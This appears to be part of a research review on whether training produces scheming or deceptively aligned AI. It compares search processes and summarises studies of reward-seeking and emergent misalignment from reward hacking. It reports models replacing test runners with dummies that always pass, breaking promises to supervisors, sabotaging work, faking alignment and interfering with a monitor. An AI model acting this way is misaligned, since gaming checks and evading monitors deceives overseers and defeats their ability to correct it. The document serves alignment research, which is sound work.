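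If two models behave identically in training, they get the same score, so which one training produces depends on implicit bias. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model of somewhat better than human ability, trained with standard methods. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put it at perhaps 0.1% or less for future AI systems. Most of the arguments on both sides concern gradient descent, and only some apply to other search processes.

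### Simplicity and speed

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that gradient descent will produce schemers by default. He compares three kinds of model that understand what the developers want and behave perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the developers' objective built in. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to that objective, such as "whatever my developers intend", and works out what it is. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and pursues the developers' objective as a means to that goal.

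One version of the argument assumes that training tends to reach the simplest solution whatever route it takes. All three models need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in how long a description their goals need. The internally aligned model's goals have to include everything the developers want, while the deceptive model needs only a simple goal, such as getting gold coins for ever. The more complex the developers' objective is, the greater the deceptive model's advantage.

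Carlsmith doubts that this advantage is large, because any capable model already has to represent concepts such as honesty, human values and reward. Suppose a model has a million concepts and can refer to any of them equally easily. Referring to one then takes about 20 bits, however complex the concept is, so "human values" takes no more bits than "gold coins".

Hubinger thinks the deceptive model has a lead over the aligned one but doesn't know whether that lead is nearer 10 bits or 10,000. A lead of 10 bits would make the deceptive model about a thousand times as likely as the aligned one. A search process with a tenfold preference for aligned models would cancel about a third of that lead, but would not noticeably reduce a lead of 10,000 bits. Much of the preference for simple functions seems to come from how parameters map to behaviour, so evolution on the same network would probably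 share it.

A bias towards fast computation makes deception less likely, because a deceptive model has to work out that good behaviour serves its real goal, while an aligned model can skip that step. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage a deceptive model gets from having a simpler goal, and suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure.

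Hubinger is less hopeful, because models selected for speed seem to generalise badly. The evidence is that, among translation models of different sizes, those only just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. This evidence is indirect, since a smaller network differs in more than speed. Developers can penalise slow reasoning in the score of almost any search, so the argument about speed depends more on the score than on the search process.

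### The path that training takes

Hubinger's other version of the argument assumes that the path training takes affects the resulting model. This dependence seems especially strong in RL, where repeating the same set-up can give very different results. Early in training, a model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as running to the right because the coin is usually there. Training then improves these substitutes and the model's knowledge of the world at the same time.

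Improving a model's substitute goal brings smaller gains as it gets closer to the intended goal. The essay *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* points out that if the two goals already agree in 99% of cases, only the other 1% provide any training signal. The model will therefore probably understand its training process before its goal is exactly right. At that point, gradient descent could keep making many small corrections to the goal, or it could extend the existing goal from the current episode into the indefinite future. For example, a model that wants gold coins forever and understands training has a reason to do whatever training rewards, so this single change would immediately produce perfect training performance.

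The weak point is the assumption that gradient descent can make that change in small steps. Each step must improve the reward for gradient descent to take it, and Carlsmith asks whether each one would. Caring slightly more about the future may not be enough to make a model game its training. Carlsmith also notes that early training will already have brought the model close to several goals that earn high reward without scheming.

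This argument depends heavily on the search process. Mutation can skip intermediate steps that bring no benefit, but it has to produce the whole change by chance. The diminishing returns also come partly from gradient methods. When scores are exact, selection by rank spreads a small improvement as fast as a large one, so a genetic algorithm could keep correcting a nearly perfect goal after gradient descent had slowed down.

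Noise limits that advantage. If each candidate attempts its own 1,000 random tasks and succeeds on 99% of them, its measured success rate typically varies by 0.3 percentage points by chance, so an improvement of 0.1 points would often go unnoticed.

The search process also affects how far ahead training rewards a model for planning. Carlsmith defines an episode as the time span over which training actively pressures a model to optimise, which may be longer than a single task. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, adding an outer loop lengthened that span although the reward stayed the same. Until a model understands its training, that training discourages any goal that makes it give up reward within the episode for later gains. A longer episode weakens this protection against such goals.

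### Counting possible models

Carlsmith's counting argument is that more possible schemers than non-schemers would earn full reward, so training should produce a schemer, other things being equal. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn full reward, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, since any of these would give it a reason to behave well in training.

Carlsmith does not rely on this strict version, because training may favour one class of model over another. Similarly, if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may eat at the only Mexican restaurant in an area with ten Chinese ones. Carlsmith gives more weight to a weaker, "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention.

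Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each of the other problems has 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

19,999^99,999,008.

Almost all of these functions fail on new problems, yet the trained network generalises. Belrose and Pope also cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training data and fail on everything else. These networks were often close, in parameter space, to the ones that ordinary training finds. Bad solutions are therefore available, but gradient descent avoids them. Both versions of the counting argument need to assume that every possible outcome of training is equally likely, and Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't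 assume this.

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay objected that it should count parameter settings, not functions. Simple functions correspond to more parameter settings than complicated ones, so counting parameter settings correctly predicts that networks generalise, but it might still favour schemers if their goals are simpler. On this view, the counting and simplicity arguments are the same. Belrose and Pope anticipate part of this reply, noting that if "simple" just means "likely", nobody can use simplicity to show that schemers are likely.

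Whether counting is legitimate depends on the search. Counting parameter settings gives exactly the right odds for random search, but only an approximation for gradient descent, which Mingard and colleagues tested only on small classifiers. None of the searches compared here weights all functions equally, as the addition example does. RL on a language model starts from a pretrained model, so the relevant count is the number of schemers RL can reach from that model, which depends largely on what the model learned from text.

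Belrose and Pope also argue that one can predict a model's goals from its training data. They describe RL as a generalised form of imitation, in which the model imitates its better attempts and avoids its worse ones. Their argument is less reassuring for RL than for supervised training, because the model generates the attempts itself and a flawed score may rate an exploit among the better ones. The model could then learn a habit of satisfying the grader from that data.

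### Human evolution as an analogy

Some writers who expect misaligned AI point out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet hardly anyone makes that their goal. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution selected learning processes instead of behaviour. A genome builds a brain, which learns throughout its life. If a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. When the person dies, what the brain learned is lost, except for what culture passes on.

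On this account, modern people are like new training runs on different data, not like a trained model in unfamiliar surroundings. Their lack of interest in genetic fitness is therefore weak evidence about how a single trained model will generalise.

Pope's argument does not fully support the conclusion that nobody should use evolution even as an illustration when forecasting the pace of AI development. Evolution and gradient descent both select motives only through the behaviour those motives have produced so far, and Pope's distinction does not remove that similarity.

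The distinction also doesn't separate evolutionary search from gradient descent. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms usually change a network's parameters directly, and the network learns nothing during its lifetime. Human evolution is therefore about as poor an analogy for them as for gradient descent. Population-based training has two levels, but it copies what the networks have learned along with their settings. The closest parallel to human evolution would be a search over learning rules that trains every new learner from scratch. Pope argues that developers use little computing power for such searches because training one large model works better.

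### Parts that don't affect the score

A schemer would have some machinery that does nothing in training, such as whatever would make it act against its developers when it had the opportunity. Its goal would also stop affecting its score. Hubinger argues that once a model games its training, it earns the same reward whether it wants gold coins or stamps. Only regularisation, which many training methods use to keep parameters small, would then push gradient descent to change the goal.

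Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that a goal with no effect on performance might "float around" among all the goals that lead to the same behaviour. A model that games its training to protect its goal might then lose the goal anyway, which could undermine its reason for scheming.

Carlsmith also imagines a person who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting the person's brain to make them better at stacking. By the end, the person may care more about bricks than about the charity. Similarly, if a model's goals are hard to separate from its skills, training that improves the skills will probably change the goals.

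Search processes treat unused parts differently. Under gradient descent, a parameter with no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero, so it stays where it is unless the developer uses weight decay, a common form of regularisation. With learning rate α and decay strength λ, weight decay shrinks an unused parameter after T steps to about

e^(−αλT)

of its original size. For α = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 37% after 100,000 steps and 0.005% after a million.

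Few parts of a network are completely idle, because different behaviours share parameters. If unused machinery interferes even slightly with the task, gradient descent calculates a correction for each parameter responsible. A genetic algorithm scores only whole networks, so it removes the interference only if a mutation happens to do so without too much other damage and the gain is large enough to affect which networks survive.

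| Search process | Part with no effect on the score | Part with a slight cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Stays fixed, or shrinks under weight decay | Each responsible parameter gets a correction |
| Genetic algorithm | Drifts as mutations accumulate | Removed only by a lucky mutation that survives selection |
| Evolution strategies | Drifts in a random walk | Corrected on average, with random drift on top |

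Drift may eventually break parts of a model that it doesn't use, or turn one goal into another. But a schemer would constantly use its reasoning about training, because that reasoning produces the behaviour that earns the reward. Any search that rewards the behaviour would therefore tend to preserve the reasoning.

Under RL, a model's own choices also influence which behaviours training reinforces. Hubinger thinks the basic argument still holds when a model learns during use, where its actions can affect its later training, because one can count everything before the first opportunity for a catastrophic action as training.

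### Changing what a model believes about its grader

These arguments concern motives that a model's behaviour in training does not reveal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to measure one such motive, reward-seeking, by changing what a model believes about its grader. If the model behaves a certain way because it thinks the grader rewards that, changing this belief should change its behaviour.

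The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards a particular coding style, for example double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy was trained on about 4,600 documents about the grader's preference and about 4,600 about the leadership's. Both copies then wrote code. If the first used double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

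The method needs an opposing party because, in early trials without one, models tended to infer that other parties shared the preference they had read about, so a change in style did not show whom the model was trying to please. The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because a capable model might recognise a statement in its prompt as a test. The documents never showed an AI system acting on the preferences, so the model couldn't imitate one.

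To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps usually pointed to the right party, except that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users in three of the four tests.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, no matter which party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

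In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. Another test about falsifying records showed the same pattern.

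Later checkpoints might simply have been better at recalling the documents. The small changes in the other gaps do not rule this out, because a model that favours neither party shows no gap however well it remembers their preferences. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other possibilities and found that none adequately explained the results.

The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that o3 became more sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted. But it covers only one training run of one model family, and in a separate study vigji could not reproduce the increase on Olmo 3. The experiment also didn't compare RL with another kind of training from the same early checkpoint, so it can't show that RL has this effect more than other searches do. It doesn't show scheming either, because the method can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from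 one that pursues it as a means to something else.

A before-and-after comparison of two other models supports a link with learned hacking. Redwood Research had used RL to train versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that cheated on coding tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version.

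### Whether learned hacking leads to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might also start to misbehave in other settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about possible hacks, either in training documents or in the prompt, and then trained them with RL in coding environments that Anthropic used in production. The models learned to hack and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned.

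Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three measures worked against the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's study: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable. Inoculation prompting changes what the hack means to the model while the search and the reward stay the same, so the wider effects do not follow from RL and a flawed score alone.

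The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of gpt-oss on programming problems with three known loopholes. When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most runs. When the descriptions came only from training documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither gpt-oss model did.

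The models hacked consistently, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among models that learned about the hacks only from documents, the highest average rate over six misalignment tests was 12.8%, in one run of the smaller Olmo model. Nearly 11 of those points came from a test of whether it would frame a colleague, where its rate was 65%. The same RL with the loopholes closed also made this model misbehave slightly more, so hacking can't account for all of its misbehaviour.

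Training on the documents made the larger model in each family misbehave more even before any RL, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase. At least in these two models, some of the misbehaviour seen after RL may therefore have come from the earlier supervised training.

Yudelson and Ivanov removed this influence by running RL without such documents. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes, and both models found hacks by themselves. For example, gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. The hacking carried over to some new environments, but the models often tried one exploit and then gave up.

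On the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, both models scored close to zero after training, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by adding a prompt that described hacking as terrible and evil. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, and the misalignment scores hardly changed.

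| Study | How models learned of the hacks | Hacking after RL | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or prompt | Yes | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues, prompt | Prompt | In all four models, in most runs | Some, inconsistent |
| Golechha and colleagues, documents | Documents | In both Olmo models, in neither gpt-oss model | Some, mostly in one test |
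| Yudelson and Ivanov | Found them during RL | In both models | Almost none |

### The starting model or the search

All the studies in the table used RL, so something else must explain why their results differ. The starting model is an obvious candidate, since hacking led to little or no wider misbehaviour in gpt-oss-120b in both studies that used it, but to more in Olmo. What a model has read about hacking may also matter. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents could teach a model to see hacking as a single trait of a malicious character, while RL alone might teach it only separate tricks.

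But the starting model is not the whole explanation. Yudelson and Ivanov also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on fixed examples, following earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned. Both models became broadly misaligned too, although RL on loopholes had not had that effect. The training examples differed as well as the search process, so the comparison doesn't show that supervised training is worse than RL. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their RL may have been too short or poorly tuned to produce the effect.

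Neither these studies nor the work on o3 compares RL with evolution. For a better test, researchers could train a model with RL until it hacks at a known rate. They would then fine-tune a fresh copy on the hacking answers from that run and train another fresh copy with evolution strategies in the same environment, until all three models hacked equally often. Applying the contrastive-belief method and the six misalignment tests to each model would show whether models that learn the same exploit through different searches have different motives.
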